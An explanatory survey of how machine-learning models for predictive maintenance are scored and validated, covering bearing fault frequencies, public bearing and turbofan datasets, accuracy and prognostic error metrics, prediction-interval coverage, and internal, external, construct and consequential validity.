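# Accuracy and validity of machine-learning predictions in industrial maintenance

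## Predictive maintenance and the data it learns from

Predictive maintenance means servicing equipment when data indicate a coming failure. Older policies are to repair a machine after it breaks or to replace its parts at fixed intervals, whether they need it or not. Predictive maintenance draws on prognostics and health management (PHM), an engineering field that uses sensor signals, models and algorithms to detect faults, identify their cause and predict when equipment will fail. PHM engineers long relied on physics-based methods. *Machine Learning Approaches for Diagnostics and Prognostics of Industrial Systems* (Su and Lee, 2023) says these methods drew on detailed knowledge of materials and failure mechanisms but often coped badly with the variety and uncertainty of real plants. Machine-learning models instead learn the relationship between sensor readings and a machine's condition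 from recorded examples. What they can learn therefore depends heavily on which machines and conditions those examples cover.

### Detection, diagnosis and prognosis

*Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Mohd Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) lists anomaly detection, diagnosis and prognosis as the three main tasks of PHM. Take a small electric motor that drives an oil pump, with an accelerometer (a vibration sensor) on the housing of one bearing. Detection means noticing that the vibration is no longer normal, for instance when it has grown over a week while speed and load stayed the same. Diagnosis means working out what is wrong, such as a pit in the bearing's outer ring rather than a bent shaft or a loose mounting. Prognosis means estimating the remaining useful life (RUL), the operating time left before the bearing can no longer do its job. If the estimate is 300 hours,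 the maintenance planner can order a bearing and wait for next week's scheduled stop, but if it is six hours, the pump has to stop tonight.

Su and Lee count a fourth task, assessment, which grades the machine's present condition before anyone forecasts its future.

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) explain in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* that detection and diagnosis are classification problems, in which the model picks a label from a list, while engineers usually treat prognosis as regression, in which the model outputs a number. The tasks also need different training data. To label a recording "outer-ring fault" with confidence, someone has to open the bearing and look, or damage it on purpose beforehand. The true remaining life is known only if the machine runs until it fails, and such run-to-failure data are scarce because maintenance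 crews replace parts before they fail.

### Training a model and testing it

Most models in this field learn from a training set, a collection of inputs paired with correct labels. The input may be a slice of raw vibration signal or a few quantities computed from it, such as its average strength or how spiky it is. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize the average penalty over the training set.

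The operator of the pump cares about a different average, the one over everything the model will meet in use. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, write it as

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

where f is the model, x an input, y its true label, L the loss, and E the average over all the cases that could arise. Nobody can compute R, because nobody has all those cases. The score on the training set is a poor substitute, since a model with enough parameters can more or less memorise the answers. Developers therefore hold back a test set that plays no part in training, and use the average loss on it as an estimate of R. They usually hold back a validation set as well, for choosing settings such as the size of a neural network. If they chose by test score, the test data would have helped to shape the model and could no longer give an unbiased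 estimate.

All this assumes that the test samples and future samples are drawn independently from the same source, which is a strong assumption for machinery. The pump's test recordings would have to resemble what the accelerometer will pick up next year, quite possibly after a fitter has installed a new bearing. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the split between training and test data should mirror the intended use. A split that puts recordings of the same bearing in both sets does not mirror it and is a common form of data leakage, in which a model can score well by using information it would not have once deployed.

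### The vibration of a damaged bearing

Much of the research concerns rolling bearings because bearing damage is a common cause of machine failure. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016), in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, cite statistics that attribute 40 to 70 per cent of failures in motors and electromechanical drives to bearing damage. Bearings are also convenient to study because an engineer can calculate in advance what many of their faults should look like.

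A ball bearing consists of two rings, a set of balls between them and a cage that keeps the balls apart. In a typical motor, the outer ring stays still in the housing and the inner ring turns with the shaft. Metal fatigue can break a small pit out of a raceway, the track on which the balls run. Each ball that crosses the pit causes a small impact, and at constant speed the impacts occur at a regular rate.

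Geometry sets that rate. Lessmeier and colleagues used a common bearing type, the 6203, with eight balls of 6.75 mm diameter whose centres lie on a circle of 28.55 mm. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the shaft makes 25 turns a second. The balls roll between a still surface and a moving one, so the cage goes round at a little under half the shaft's speed, about 9.5 turns a second. A pit in the outer ring therefore meets 8 × 9.5, or about 76, balls a second. A pit in the inner ring moves with the shaft and gains on the balls by 15.5 turns a second, so it meets about 124. The general formulas, as given in *A Deep Learning Method for Bearing Cross-Domain Fault Diagnostics*, are

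outer-race frequency = (z/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos α)

inner-race frequency = (z/2) × f × (1 + (d/D) cos α)

where z is the number of balls, f the shaft's turns per second, d the ball diameter, D the diameter of the circle through the ball centres, and α the contact angle (zero in this bearing). Faults in a ball or the cage have formulas of their own.

An ordinary frequency spectrum, which plots the strength of the vibration at each frequency, tends to obscure these rates. Each blow is brief and makes the bearing and its housing ring at their own resonance, often thousands of cycles a second. The fault frequency appears only as the rate at which the ringing swells and fades.

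Engineers recover that rhythm by envelope analysis. In *The Effect of Defect Size and Location in Roller Bearing Fault Detection*, Wen, Almutairi and colleagues (2025) struck the bearing housing of their test rig with an instrumented hammer and found that it resonated between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. They filtered the vibration signal to keep only that band, which removed the slower movements of the shaft. They then computed the envelope, a curve that traces the changing strength of the ringing, and took its frequency spectrum, called the envelope spectrum. The right band varies from machine to machine; *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an analysis that kept 300 to 2,000 Hz.

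To read an envelope spectrum, the engineer calculates the expected fault frequencies and looks for peaks there. In an example from Lessmeier and colleagues, the spectrum of a bearing with a pitted outer ring has peaks at 76.25 Hz and at two and three times that frequency. For a pitted inner ring, the main peak is at 123.3 Hz, with smaller peaks on either side at steps of 25 Hz and other peaks at multiples of the shaft speed. The side peaks arise because the pit turns with the shaft, moving in and out of the zone where the load presses hardest on the balls, so the impacts strengthen and weaken once per turn.

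Vibration peaks at a bearing's fault frequencies are good evidence of a fault, but their absence is weaker evidence that the bearing is healthy. Wen and colleagues milled a slot 1 mm wide and 11 mm long into the middle of a roller bearing's inner race and found no peak at the fault frequency, because the intact metal at either end of the slot carried the rollers smoothly across. They had designed the slot to cause no impacts, and a similar slot would be more likely to cause them in a ball bearing, because balls touch the race at a point while rollers touch it along a line. But faults in ball bearings can also be hard to detect. According to Lessmeier and colleagues, wear or corrosion spread along a raceway produces vibration over a broad range of frequencies, which is often hard to tell from noise.

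### The public datasets

Researchers repeatedly use a few public datasets. The number of physical components is a better measure of each dataset's size than the number of samples, because researchers can cut a long recording of one bearing into thousands of samples.

The best-known dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) in Ohio. Its experiments began as a trial of IQ PreAlert, a system developed at Rockwell for assessing motor bearings, and CWRU's *Project History* describes how they grew into a general database for checking diagnostic methods. The experimenters used a two-horsepower motor and made every fault by electro-discharge machining, which erodes metal with sparks. CWRU's *Apparatus & Procedures* gives the pits' diameters as 7 to 40 thousandths of an inch, or roughly 0.2 to 1 mm. CWRU's *Normal Baseline Data* page lists only four recordings of healthy bearings,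 one for each motor load. In the part of the collection that Vieira and colleagues used, they counted 18 faulty bearings and only two healthy ones, one at each end of the motor, so any result about telling healthy from faulty bearings on these data depends on those two.

Lessmeier and colleagues at Paderborn University in Germany made their dataset to find out whether a motor's electric current would reveal a bearing fault. The motor's controller can measure current anyway, whereas adding vibration sensors to small, cheap motors costs too much. The team also recorded vibration as a reference, and Vieira and colleagues analyse those vibration recordings. The set covers 32 bearings. Six are healthy, twelve have damage that the team made with sparks, a drill or an engraving tool, and fourteen have damage that grew in accelerated life tests. In those tests, the team ran 108 bearings under heavy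 load with thin oil until 18 of them showed damage. They ran these tests because they did not expect the sharp edge of a drilled or spark-cut pit to match real damage. Each bearing ran at four combinations of speed and load, with 20 four-second recordings at each, for a total of 2,560 recordings.

All the faults in the University of Ottawa's dataset developed while the bearings were running. In *University of Ottawa constant load and speed rolling-element bearing vibration*, Sehri, Dumond and Bouchard (2023) describe removing the grease from 20 bearings to speed up their deterioration and running each from healthy to failed. They recorded each bearing three times (healthy, with a developing fault, and faulty), making 60 recordings, and confirmed each fault by visual inspection and from the frequency spectrum. Five bearings failed at the inner race, five at the outer race, five at a ball and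 five at the cage. The researchers intended the data to supplement the CWRU and Paderborn datasets. They warn that it is too small and uniform to be used alone for deep learning (training large neural networks), though they also supply 24,000 images computed from the 60 recordings.

For the Ottawa set, the team recorded ball faults with no load and the other faults under a load of 400 newtons. They also changed the make of bearing after the first five tests, and the bearings with inner-race faults are numbers 1 to 5. If the numbers follow the order of the tests, a model trained on the set could separate some fault types mostly by load or make rather than by damage.

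The standard data for predicting remaining useful life come from C-MAPSS, NASA's simulator of a turbofan, the usual type of airliner engine. The datasets named after it contain no measurements from physical engines. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008) started each simulated engine with a random amount of wear, then made parts of it lose flow and efficiency at an exponential rate, also chosen at random within a limit. The losses represent an unspecified fault that keeps getting worse. The simulations were meant to give developers of prognostic methods the complete histories that real fleets rarely supply. The fourth subset on NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2022) page has 248 engine histories ("trajectories") for training and 249 for testing, with six operating conditions and faults in the fan and the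 high-pressure compressor.

A newer version, N-CMAPSS, runs the simulator on conditions recorded during real flights, but the failures are still simulated. The PHM Society, the field's professional association, used part of it for a 2021 competition. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Aircraft Engines*, an entry in that competition, describes that part as 90 simulated engines with seven failure modes. None of these five datasets records a machine in ordinary service until it breaks down.

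### High-risk settings

A setting is high-risk when a missed failure could injure people or stop a critical plant. This depends much more on how a component is used than on the component itself. For example, a missed bearing fault in a small oil pump can ruin a power station's turbine if the pump supplies the turbine's lubricating oil and no standby pump takes over. The same fault in a pump that serves a workshop press leads only to a repair and an afternoon of lost work.

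The danger of equipment failure is clearest in aviation, because a crew cannot stop mid-flight to have an engine repaired. In a chemical works or refinery, a pump or compressor that fails may release something flammable or toxic. In the energy sector, the first harm is often financial. *The transfer learning of uncertainty quantification for industrial plant fault diagnosis* (Blair, Amin et al., 2024) points to lost generation revenue and the penalties that come with it.

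False alarms also do harm in these industries, because they take healthy equipment out of service for needless work. Blair and colleagues warn that both false alarms and missed faults erode trust, and that staff may eventually ignore the system's recommendations altogether. Many of these industries also expect operating decisions to be traceable to evidence. But many machine-learning models give only a prediction, with no margin of confidence, so the plant's engineers have little to use when they calculate risk.

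## What an accuracy score measures

The simplest score for a fault detector is accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the labels in the test set. Even when the test data are sound, accuracy counts missed failures and false alarms equally, though they cost a plant very different amounts. Scores for predictions of remaining useful life can likewise treat overestimates and underestimates the same, though a forecast that is 20 hours too long is usually more dangerous than one that is 20 hours too short.

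### Accuracy when failures are rare

Suppose that a model predicts, for each machine and each week, whether a failure is coming. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of pre-failure weeks in which it raises an alarm. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of healthy weeks in which it raises none. Vieira and colleagues express accuracy in terms of these two rates:

accuracy = (1 − p) × TNR + p × TPR

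where p is the prevalence, the share of all cases that are faulty. When failures are rare, p is close to zero and accuracy is almost the same thing as TNR.

If 100 of 10,000 machine-weeks precede a failure, p is 0.01. A program that always predicts "healthy" has a TNR of 1 and a TPR of 0, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. A model that catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the healthy weeks has an accuracy of 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 94.95 per cent, which is about four points lower than that of the program that never detects a failure.

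Accuracy gives a missed failure and a false alarm the same weight, so a model that never predicts a failure scores higher than one that catches 90 failures but raises 495 false alarms. The second model is still the better choice if a missed failure costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. That is surely true of a pump that supplies a turbine's lubricating oil, but may not be true of one that powers a workshop press.

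Class imbalance, the unequal frequency of the labels, is often reversed in laboratory data, with more damaged examples than healthy ones. In the Paderborn set, 26 of the 32 bearings are damaged and each bearing has the same number of recordings, so a program that always predicted "damaged" would be 81 per cent accurate.

With more than two labels, accuracy also doesn't show which labels a model confuses. If a model mistakes an inner-race fault for an outer-race fault, the crew still opens the bearing and finds the damage, but if it labels the bearing healthy, nobody checks it. Both count as one error. Vieira and colleagues therefore replace the single choice among labels with a separate yes-or-no question for each type of fault, which also lets a model report two faults at once. The change helps with the CWRU data, which have few healthy bearings, because a bearing with an outer-race fault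 can serve as a negative example for the inner-race question.

### Balanced accuracy, precision and AUROC

Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportions of each class that a model identifies correctly. With two classes it is (TPR + TNR)/2, which gives 50 per cent for the program that always predicts "healthy" and 92.5 per cent for the model in the example. The formula does not include prevalence, but the score also does not show how much work the alarms create. A model that caught 95 of the 100 failures and raised false alarms in 10 per cent of healthy weeks would also score 92.5 per cent, with 990 false alarms instead of 495.

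The maintenance crew will first notice precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which here is 90 out of 585, or about 15 per cent. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. On a test set in which half the cases were faulty, the same model, with the same TPR and TNR, would have a precision of almost 95 per cent. High precision on laboratory data is therefore a poor guide to precision in a plant where failures are rare. Precision also leaves out missed failures, so a model that raised only one alarm, correctly, and missed the other 99 failures would have a precision of 100 per cent.

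Many classifiers compute a score for each case, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the true negative rate (TNR), for every possible threshold. The area under that curve (AUROC) equals the probability that the model gives a random faulty case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vieira and colleagues favour AUROC because it doesn't depend on prevalence or the choice of threshold.

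But a plant has to choose a threshold, and two models with the same AUROC can then perform very differently. A model that ranks 80 of the 100 failures above every healthy week and scatters the other 20 at random among the healthy weeks has an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. It can catch 80 failures with no false alarms. A model that ranks every failure above 90 per cent of the healthy weeks and below the remaining 10 per cent also has an AUROC of 0.9, but it raises 990 false alarms before it catches any failures.

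### Errors in remaining useful life

For prognosis, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). If e is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, then

RMSE = √(average of e²)

The root-mean-square error is in the same units as the prediction, such as hours or, for the C-MAPSS engines, operating cycles. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but it also removes the sign, so a prediction 20 cycles too short and one 20 cycles too long each contribute 400 to the sum.

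NASA's asymmetric score, which the organisers of a 2008 PHM competition used to rank entries, keeps the sign. Adeel (2026), in *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS*, gives the penalty for each engine as

exp(−e/13) − 1 if e is negative (an early prediction)

exp(e/10) − 1 if e is zero or positive (a late prediction)

A late prediction overestimates the remaining life, so maintenance may come too late. The penalty for a 20-cycle error is about 3.66 if the prediction is early and 6.39 if it is late. The score is the sum of the penalties, and lower is better.

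Because the penalties grow exponentially, a few engines can account for most of the total. A single prediction that is 100 cycles late adds about 22,000 to the score, which is more than 3,400 predictions that are each 20 cycles late add together. The total also rises with the number of engines tested, so *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) divides it by the number of test samples before comparing datasets.

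Adeel found a case in which RMSE improved but the NASA score worsened. The model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and the data were the second C-MAPSS subset, which has six operating conditions. Rescaling the sensor readings separately for each condition reduced the RMSE from 29.20 to 28.18 cycles but raised the NASA score from 12,616 to 13,289. The increase came from early predictions, whose contribution rose from about 11,924 to 12,602, while that of late predictions fell from 693 to 687. Early predictions made up about 95 per cent of the score, even though it is designed to penalise late ones more heavily.

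This is partly because Adeel trained the model, as is common, to treat any engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125, and 57 of the 259 test engines had more. A model that never predicts above 125 will predict failure at least 70 cycles too early for an engine with 195 cycles left, which adds a penalty of about 217 or more. The rise in the score is also uncertain. It appeared in eight of ten runs with different random seeds, but when Adeel resampled the test engines, the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −2,119 to +3,706.

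The same cap makes published errors hard to compare. Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, reports an RMSE of 15.37 on this subset, little more than half of Adeel's 28.18. Adeel left the true lives in the test set uncapped, but Robinson appears to have capped them. Robinson gives the average width of the model's prediction intervals both in cycles and as a share of the range of true lives, which implies a range of only about 119 cycles. The two models also differ, but part of the gap in RMSE probably comes from the labels.

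The choice of score can also change how models rank. In *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) computed other measures for the ten best entries in the 2008 competition. On the final validation set, the sixth-place entry had a smaller mean squared error than those in fourth and fifth, and the runner-up had a smaller mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, ignoring sign) than the winner. They conclude that there may be no universal measure and that the choice should depend on the application.

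### When in a machine's life the errors occur

Some models predict repeatedly as a fault develops. In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010) object to averaging the errors of all those predictions into one figure. Soon after a fault appears, a model has little data on how it is growing and must predict a long way ahead. Near failure, the task is easier, but accuracy matters more.

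*Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction* (Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao, 2025) compares three models at four points in the lives of simulated N-CMAPSS engines. One model had a mean absolute error of 41.22 cycles at cycle 5 and 5.25 at cycle 45. Its average error over the four points was 21.55 cycles, compared with 6.46 and 7.53 for the other models, but it was the most accurate of the three at cycle 45, the last point.

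The alpha-lambda criterion, which Saxena and colleagues describe, tests a prediction at a chosen moment instead. Lambda (λ) fixes the moment, as a fraction of the time from the first prediction to the failure. Alpha (α) fixes the tolerance, as a fraction of the true remaining life. The prediction passes if

(1 − α) × true RUL ≤ predicted RUL ≤ (1 + α) × true RUL

If a bearing fails 400 hours after the first prediction and α is 0.1, a prediction made at λ = 0.5, with 200 hours left, passes if it is from 180 to 220 hours. At λ = 0.9, with 40 hours left, it must be from 36 to 44 hours. On a graph of remaining life against time, these limits form a cone that narrows towards the failure. If the model outputs a probability distribution, the prediction passes only if the share of the probability inside the limits meets a threshold chosen by the user.

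A pass-or-fail result doesn't show the size of the error, so a prediction that is 11 per cent out fails just as one that is 80 per cent out does. Saxena and colleagues also define relative accuracy, which is 1 minus the error as a fraction of the true remaining life. The basic pass-or-fail limits allow the same error for late predictions as for early ones, though a user can set a stricter limit for late ones. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) uses a related score, the percentage of predictions within 20 per cent of the true remaining life.

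Researchers working with the C-MAPSS data have been slow to adopt these checks. In a second 2014 paper, *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena reviewed 40 publications, of which ten used the NASA score and only two used the alpha-lambda criterion. One obstacle is that the official test requires a single prediction per engine, from records that stop before the engine fails, whereas the alpha-lambda criterion suits a model that keeps updating its forecast. A machine in service may never fail, and Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar (2026), in *Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms*, propose using its present condition as the endpoint instead.

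### Prediction intervals and coverage

A planner who reads "60 cycles left" also needs to know how wrong that figure might be. A prediction interval gives a range, say 35 to 85 cycles, and a target probability that the true value lies inside it. Coverage is the share of test cases in which the true value falls within the interval. Intervals can reach any coverage if they are wide enough, so researchers also report their average width.

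Robinson built intervals with a target coverage of 90 per cent for all four C-MAPSS subsets. The method, a form of conformal prediction, starts with a model's estimates of the upper and lower limits. It compares these with the true lives of engines held back from training, then shifts the limits until they reach the target on those engines. In theory, this achieves the target coverage on average for new engines, as long as they are statistically interchangeable with the ones held back. Robinson notes that this condition holds only approximately for engines that are wearing out. Measured coverage was 88 to 92 per cent, with average widths of 42 to 59 cycles. Intervals that wide may be little help in deciding whether an engine can make another 30 flights.

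An average can also hide poor coverage where it matters. On the second subset, the intervals covered 91 per cent of all engines but only 77 per cent of those with 20 to 40 cycles left. The 77 per cent is a rough figure because only some of the 259 test engines fall into that group, but a planner would soon have to act on these engines. Predictions of steel fatigue strength can have the same problem. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compares seven ways of building intervals and finds four of them defensible on overall coverage. The differences that mattered appeared only when the researchers examined coverage under particular conditions.

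Coverage also counts misses on both sides of the interval equally. If the true life is shorter than the lower limit, the engine fails before the earliest date in the forecast. If it is longer than the upper limit, the engine will probably be removed too soon. On the fourth subset, which has 248 test engines, the true life fell below Robinson's standard intervals for 16 engines and above them for 7. Robinson then built intervals that allowed fewer misses below the lower limit and more above the upper, and the counts became 5 and 14. Coverage rose only from 91 to 92 per cent, and the average width grew from 56.2 to 58.5 cycles.

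### Accuracy and the time left to act

A forecast can be accurate but come too late to be useful. *Evaluating RUL Predictive Models* (El-Thalji, Usman and Ali, 2026) examines how accuracy changes with the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a model has to forecast. The study used 50 days of vibration data from a failing bearing in a 2-megawatt wind turbine, and run-to-failure bearing tests from the University of Cincinnati. It compared two statistical forecasting methods, ARIMA and Prophet, and three neural networks, LSTM, GRU and PatchTST. Each model was trained on the first 20 days to forecast the next 30, then on 40 days to forecast 10, and finally on 47 to forecast 3.

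"Accuracy" here means 100 minus the mean absolute percentage error, the average error as a percentage of the true value. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Turbine, 30 days | Turbine, 10 days | Turbine, 3 days | Cincinnati, 30 days | Cincinnati, 10 days | Cincinnati, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 11.64 | 56.56 | 90.63 | 77.35 | 82.04 | 98.25 |
| Prophet | 72.67 | 66.12 | 89.81 | 86.62 | 81.03 | 96.76 |
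| LSTM | 34.46 | 59.04 | 79.72 | 84.86 | 70.72 | 95.14 |
| GRU | 33.77 | 54.77 | 90.39 | 76.56 | 73.21 | 95.18 |
| PatchTST | 33.99 | 18.13 | 67.64 | 46.12 | 33.79 | 30.29 |

Accuracy was highest at the three-day horizon in nine of the ten pairings of model and dataset. The exception was PatchTST on the Cincinnati data. The best model also changed with the horizon. ARIMA came first at three days on both datasets, and Prophet came first at 30 days.

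The study is weaker evidence about the effect of the forecast horizon than the table suggests. The models that forecast three days learned from 47 days of data, while those that forecast 30 days learned from only 20, so the extra training data may account for much of the improvement at the shorter horizon. Moving the training cut-off by one day could also change accuracy sharply. On the turbine data, ARIMA's accuracy was about 83 per cent after 39 days of training, 57 per cent after 40 and 7 per cent after 41.

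ARIMA's winning score on the turbine data is doubtful for another reason. The models appear to have forecast a curve of the bearing's degradation, not a number of days, since ARIMA's average error was only 0.025, about 9 per cent of the true values. Over the last three days, its forecast scored 90.63 per cent but had an R² of −0.60. A negative R² means that the model's squared errors added up to more than those from always guessing the average of the true values. ARIMA's forecast was close to the right level but did not follow the direction or shape of the degradation.

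El-Thalji and colleagues assume that a fault is at an early stage and fairly simple to repair 30 days before failure, but has damaged several components by three days before. If an operator needs two weeks to get a crane and a new bearing to the turbine, a three-day forecast comes too late however accurate it is. That operator should compare the models at 30 days, where the best score on the turbine data was Prophet's 72.67 per cent.

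## What makes a prediction valid

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports relying on a model's predictions for a stated real-world use, so it depends on the use as well as the model. For example, three days' warning of a bearing failure may be enough for a wind-farm operator with a spare bearing and a crew on site, but too late for an operator without them, even though the model and its score are the same.

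The concept of validity comes from psychological and educational testing. A school exam can be good evidence of what a pupil knows about chemistry but poor evidence that the pupil would make a good nurse. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to AI. They argue that the wider the gap between what a test measured and what is claimed from it, the stronger the evidence has to be. A model that finds pits in outer rings on one test rig will plausibly find them on a second rig with the same type of bearing. The claim that the model can identify which pumps in a plant are safe to run until summer is much bigger and needs stronger evidence.

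Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw (∧ means "and", → means "implies"). They recommend stating the conclusion first, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, has a shorter version in three questions: what does someone claim, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two?

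### The parts of validity

Suppose the operators of a plant with 40 small oil pumps want to stop a pump and open its bearing whenever a model flags an outer-ring fault. Internal validity means the test gave a sound estimate of the model's performance on cases like those in the test. External validity means the estimate also holds for the plant's own pumps. Construct validity means the labels measured the condition the operators care about. Consequential validity means acting on the alarms leads to better maintenance than the operators would otherwise do.

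Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a sound estimate needs enough test samples, which must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one source. Bearing datasets often have too few independent samples. The Paderborn set, for example, has 480 recordings of healthy bearings, but they come from only six bearings. If a model raises no false alarms on them, and its predictions for the same bearing tend to be right or wrong together, the evidence is closer to six independent results than to 480. A model that raises false alarms on 39 per cent of healthy bearings would still raise none on all six about one time in 20. With 480 independent results, a model would have the same chance of raising none only if its false-alarm rate were about 0.6 per cent.

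Some researchers use "internal validity" differently. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) also use it to cover whether the inputs have a defensible causal link with the label. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for whether access to an AI system caused a difference in results.

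When a model has been tested only on a test rig, it is hard to establish from those data alone that its predictions will be valid for a plant's pumps, which may differ from the rig in make, speed, mounting and sensor. The most direct evidence of this external validity is a test of the model on a sample of the plant's pumps. Less directly, an engineer can compare the rig's speeds, loads and damage with those in the plant and argue that the remaining differences should not affect the predictions.

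Consequential validity depends as much on the people who receive the alarms as on the model. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) go further in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, arguing that a system's effectiveness depends much less on the accuracy of its alerts than on how operators respond. They do not measure this, but their example is persuasive. Repairing a wind turbine takes a spare part, transport, available staff and suitable weather, so a correct alarm achieves little if one of these is missing. To find out whether alarms improve maintenance, a company would have to compare similar machines with and without alarms, ideally choosing at random which machines get the model.

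### What a remaining-life label measures

Construct validity is easiest to overlook because a dataset arrives with its labels already attached. The most common label for a bearing that runs to failure is a straight line. If the bearing lasts T hours, its label after t hours is

R = 1 − t/T

so a bearing that lasts 400 hours has the label 0.75 after 100 hours and 0.5 after 200. Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, point out that the vibration may hardly change over those hours and then rise steeply near the end. A model that learns from such a bearing has to give different answers to nearly identical inputs. A larger network would not help if the early signal carries no information about how long the bearing will last.

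Whether the straight line is a bad label depends on what it should measure. For a planner who wants to know how many hours a bearing has left, the line is correct by definition, because remaining time falls at a constant rate. The line is wrong as a measure of damage for any bearing that stays sound for months and then deteriorates within days. A researcher who trains a model on the line and then calls its output the bearing's "health" is presenting an estimate of remaining time as a measure of damage.

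Researchers have to choose the point at which a bearing counts as failed. In the XJTU-SY dataset, which Mousaei Shir-Mohammad and colleagues used, the experimenters stopped each of the 15 bearing tests when vibration became severe compared with its normal level. "Failure" in these data therefore means a level of vibration, which a bearing may reach well before it seizes.

The team built an alternative label from the vibration signal. For each complete run, they combined steadily changing features of the signal into one health indicator and divided the run into early, middle and late stages. They then fitted a curve that falls gently at first, then faster, then steeply. On three failures from the University of Cincinnati tests, this curve followed the indicator more closely than the best-fitting straight line, with an RMSE 3.6, 8.8 and 18.2 per cent lower. The improvement is uncertain because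 all three 95 per cent intervals, calculated by resampling blocks of each run, included zero. The indicator also comes from vibration, so the closer fit is evidence that the curve tracks vibration, not that it predicts the time of failure.

Their prediction results show that a model can be valid in one respect but not in another. A combination of two neural networks, developed on 12 XJTU-SY bearings and tested on the other three, reached an R² of 0.96 out of a possible 1. Because the three test bearings played no part in training, the estimate is reasonably sound for such a small test. But the output is a position on a fitted curve, and the researchers warn against reading it as minutes or hours. In a further experiment, they trained the same design on some Cincinnati runs and tested it on another, and external validity was poor. The average R² was −3.86 with the straight-line label and −2.30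 with the curved one. The curved label reduced the error by 10.7 per cent, but the model still did far worse than always guessing each run's average.

According to *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), most deep-learning work on the C-MAPSS engines caps remaining life at 125 cycles for the uneventful early period, as Adeel did. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) uses a cap of 130, on the grounds that compressor wear is negligible early on. A capped label mixes two constructs, since a value at the cap means "no noticeable wear yet" and a lower value means time left.

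A stricter cap also lowered the RMSE in *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses the N-CMAPSS engines. Labels can vary even within a single study. *CARLE* (2025), a model for bearings, used straight-line labels on the XJTU-SY dataset and piecewise labels on the PRONOSTIA dataset.

### Reliability, robustness, calibration and verification

Engineers and researchers use several other words for a trustworthy model, and any of them can apply to a model that is not valid for a particular use. Coston and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which results are repeatable, consistent and stable, and call it necessary but not sufficient for validity. For example, a model that labels every bearing from one supplier as faulty is consistent, but it is mostly wrong if most of those bearings are sound. Engineers, however, call a pump reliable when it rarely breaks down, and people often call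 a model reliable when they mean that it is usually right.

Robustness means that a model's performance remains stable when operating conditions or the quality of the sensor data change. It supports external validity, but a model could perform consistently across ten plants even if its labels measure the wrong thing. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. If one machine-week in 100 precedes a failure, a program that gives every machine a 1 per cent risk every week is perfectly calibrated but does not help maintenance staff choose which machine to inspect.

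Software verification checks that a program meets its specification. An engineer can verify that the code computes an envelope spectrum correctly and passes every alarm to the control room. But if the training labels were wrong, the verified program will still make wrong predictions.

Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, argue that four characteristics are as vital as accuracy:

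- uncertainty, meaning that the model quantifies how unsure its forecast is and, where possible, reduces that uncertainty;
- robustness, meaning high performance across diverse conditions;
- interpretability, meaning that someone can connect the model's parameters with something physical and explain its predictions;
- feasibility, meaning that the model can learn and perform well from a realistic amount of data.

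Research has found that machine-learning models are highly accurate but often give poor estimates of uncertainty and adapt badly to new conditions. Stochastic models, which treat wear as a random process, tend to cope better with limited or variable data.

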